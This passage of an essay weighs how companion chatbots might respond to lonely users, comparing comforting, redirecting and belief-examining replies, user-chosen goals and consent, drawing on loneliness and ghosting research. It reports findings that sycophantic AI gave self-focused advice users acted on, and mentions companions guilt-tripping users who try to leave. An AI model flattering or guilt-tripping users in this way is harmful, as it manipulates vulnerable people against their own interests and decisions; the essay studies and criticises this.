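Human relationships may be valuable in ways that a loneliness score doesn't measure. Bloom tells Nautilus that dealing with a real person has intrinsic value, and that people improve because others disagree with them and have things of their own to say. A loneliness researcher writing in Fortune (2026) argues that connection requires two people to matter to each other. Even if a companion AI tells a user that he matters, he can't care for it as he could for a sick friend, for example by cooking dinner.

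Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view. He says in Osmonbekov's article that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't provide the sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there". This is doubtful as a claim about what users feel, because people in the short experiments felt heard, and in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, those with a sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. But his point that nobody is there would hold even if every user felt understood.

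Two widowers might be equally content, though one talks to a chatbot every evening and the other talks to a neighbour who needs his help with her garden and would knock if his curtains stayed closed. Most people would prefer the second life, for practical as well as sentimental reasons, because the neighbour can drive him to hospital or introduce him to her friends.

That doesn't make it wrong for the first man to have a chatbot. If he has no such neighbour, taking the chatbot away won't give him one. The value of human relationships counts against a chatbot only as far as it displaces or worsens them, so this argument needs the kind of evidence the French trial has begun to provide.

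### From treatment research to design

Loneliness research gives less support for designing companion AI to steer users toward other people than advocates of steering may think. Telling users to go and see people is an attempt to add contact, and it lacks the support that cognitive treatment has. Even the programmes that successfully added contact did more than give advice.

The loneliness treatments with the best record help people examine what they expect of others and then test those expectations. A companion AI could try to do the same. This differs from satisfying users because it may mean questioning something they want confirmed, and from steering them because it aims for a more accurate view of other people, not more time with them. For example, a woman who examines a friendship carefully may decide that the friend treats her badly and see less of him.

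This inference has several weak points. The meta-analyses found only a small and uncertain advantage for psychological treatment over contact, and new students became less lonely when researchers simply gave them a partner. Most successful treatments were structured courses lasting weeks, and a few questions in a chat may not have the same effect. Participants had also signed up for help, whereas a user who opens an app to complain about his day has not and may resent having his beliefs examined.

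The inference also depends on lonely people often being wrong about others. Some of the best evidence comes from *Bridging the empathy perception gap fosters social connection* (2025), in which Pei, Grayson and colleagues studied 5,192 Stanford undergraduates. Students estimated that 87% of their peers would help someone who was feeling bad, while 95.5% said they themselves would. Lonelier students underestimated their peers more, and students who underestimated them more became slightly lonelier over time. However, people may exaggerate their own kindness, so some of the students' doubts could have been justified.

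Pei and colleagues then ran an experiment with 391 first-year students. Some received messages and saw posters with the real survey figures. Others got daily suggestions, such as inviting a friend for coffee, and planned when and where to do it. A third group got both, and the rest got neither. Three months later, 46% of students in the three treated groups signed up for an event to meet new people, compared with 29% of the untreated students. After four months, treated students named 0.44 more close friends on average.

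This is close to what a companion could do, and it seems to have changed behaviour as well as beliefs. But the difference in close friends had disappeared by six months, and long-term well-being, a measure that included loneliness, did not improve. The groups were also too small to compare separately, so the main analysis pooled the three treatments and can't show whether correcting beliefs helped more than suggesting coffee. Pei and colleagues note that programmes which promote social interaction generally reduce loneliness in young adults, which is another reason not to dismiss contact.

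### Three replies to the same message

Suppose a man tells his companion that his friend Leila has gone quiet and must be tired of him. Here are three possible replies:

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Comforting | I'm sorry. It hurts when someone you care about goes quiet. I'm happy to talk about it for as long as you like. |
| Redirecting | That sounds hard. Why not call her, or see another friend this weekend? Spending time with people might help. |
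| Examining the belief | That sounds painful. What makes you think she's tired of you? Could there be another reason? If you're unsure, we could write her a short message. |

The comforting reply has the best evidence for making him feel better tonight, which comes from the short experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. There is little reason to expect much of that relief to last, and the reply leaves his belief about Leila unchanged.

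The evidence against sycophantic AI applies only indirectly to a comforting reply that doesn't endorse the user's belief. It would apply more directly to a reply such as "You deserve better friends than her", which is much riskier because it judges someone the AI has never heard from. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions did, and that people were more inclined to act on it.

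The case for the redirecting reply is stronger than the weak evidence for bare advice might suggest, because people tend to underestimate how welcome a message will be. Dolan (2022), in *Study identifies a robust tendency to underestimate how much others appreciate*, describes studies by Peggy Liu and colleagues with more than 5,900 participants. In some of them, people sent a note to someone they hadn't been in touch with for a while, and recipients appreciated it more than the senders had predicted. Stanford Psychology Podcast's *Nicholas Epley* (2026) describes Epley's broader idea of "undersociality", that people may be less social than is good for them.

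The effect is real but small. Clearer Thinking's *Report #7* repeated one of Liu's studies with 742 people, who each thought of an acquaintance they got on well with. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who imagined getting in touch expected the acquaintance's appreciation to be 4.46, while those who imagined hearing from the acquaintance rated their own at 4.77, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Liu told Dolan that the research covered people with a history of good interactions and did not examine contact after a falling-out. The research therefore gives the man reason to be a little more hopeful, but it doesn't predict how Leila would respond.

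He may also be too sure of rejection to call. The third reply addresses that by asking for his reasons and suggesting a message he could send as a test. The CBT trials and, to some extent, the Stanford experiment support this approach, but no trial has compared the three replies. This approach is also the most demanding for him. If he has had a terrible day and wants sympathy, questions about evidence may feel like an interrogation.

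The companion shouldn't assume that he is wrong. Gili Freedman, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports a survey of about 750 people in which 39% said a friend had ghosted them, or ended the relationship by cutting off contact. The survey counted people who had ever had this experience, and most people have had many friends, so the result doesn't imply a 39% chance that Leila has ghosted him. But ghosting is common enough that saying "I'm sure she's just busy" would be careless.

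The companion could combine the replies by sympathising, then asking whether he would like to talk about how it feels or work out what might have happened. This comforts him without assuming that comfort is all he wants.

### When the friend really has left

Now suppose Leila has ignored three messages over two months and told a mutual friend that she doesn't want to see him. His belief is well supported, and the same replies look quite different.

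Comfort becomes more important. University of Georgia's *The relationship between ghosting and closure* describes research in which people ghosted by a friend felt just as bad about the relationship as those ghosted by a romantic partner. Suggesting that he call Leila is now bad advice and could lead him to pester someone who wants to be left alone. If he has another friend, suggesting that he see them may still be useful.

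Asking the man what else could explain Leila's silence would be harmful, because it would pressure him to doubt something he has good reason to believe. He may still hold other beliefs worth examining, such as that she never cared about him or that everyone leaves in the end. *Ghosting* (2024) reports experiments in which people who ghosted someone cared more about that person's well-being than the person realised, and had disappeared partly to avoid hurting the person's feelings. Leila may therefore have cared about him even if she has left.

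A companion could tell him about this research, but it shouldn't claim to know Leila's reasons or suggest that her concern means she wants him back. Freedman and colleagues asked 80 people who had both ghosted someone and been ghosted to describe the experiences. Participants recalled more guilt from ghosting someone than from being ghosted, but also more relief and pride. Leila may wish him well and still be glad the friendship is over.

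The companion usually can't tell at first which of these situations it faces. "She's gone quiet" fits both, so it needs to ask what happened before offering an interpretation.

### Asking users what the companion is for

Much of the conflict between satisfying users and steering them disappears if users choose the goal. A developer could ask new users whether they want company, practice for difficult conversations, help staying in touch with people, or a mix. If a woman says in January that she wants to see more of her old friends, a reminder in March serves a goal she set. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI could use evidence and sound arguments to help people change their behaviour if they want to.

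She should also be able to change her mind. By March she may have seen her friends and remembered why she stopped seeing them, or she may be caring for a sick parent and have no energy to socialize. A companion could ask every month or so whether the goal still suits her and accept the answer. If it kept pressing her because of what she said in January, it would be using her consent against her.

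A serious weakness of user-set goals is that the AI may influence how users revise them. Someone who has talked to a warm companion until midnight may agree to drop all reminders and regret it in the morning. It would be fairer to ask her the next day, on a plain settings page instead of in the companion's voice, and to show her how much time she has spent with it. She should still be able to stop any reminder immediately, because if she can't switch the steering off, she is no longer agreeing to it.

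Companies could also bias the answers through wording. "Would you like me to be there for you?" and "Would you like help seeing more of your friends?" could lead the same person to make different choices. And many people never change a default. Bloom points out that users can ask their companions for less flattery and more disagreement, but those who would benefit most may be the least likely to do so.

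In experiments, more than half of participants offered three styles of AI chose the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that style options alone are unlikely to be enough, and they think prevention will depend mainly on how developers build the models. They are probably right about some behaviour. No AI should guilt-trip users by default when they try to leave, because guilt-tripping works by making it harder for them to act on their own decision.

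Bloom's argument for comfort is most persuasive for people with advanced dementia, but consent is also most difficult for them. They may not understand that the companion is a machine or remember agreeing to use it. Someone who knows the person would have to decide for her, and should watch for distress and less frequent visits. Her family may visit less if the chatbot eases their guilt, and she may be unable to object.

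For other adults, the experiment on styles leaves a question open, because participants who were asked which AI they wanted to keep talking to might have answered differently if asked what they wanted to be different about their lives in six months. A developer could find out by asking each new user one of these two questions at random, basing the companion's behaviour on the answer, and asking six months later whether the user was glad the companion had behaved that way.
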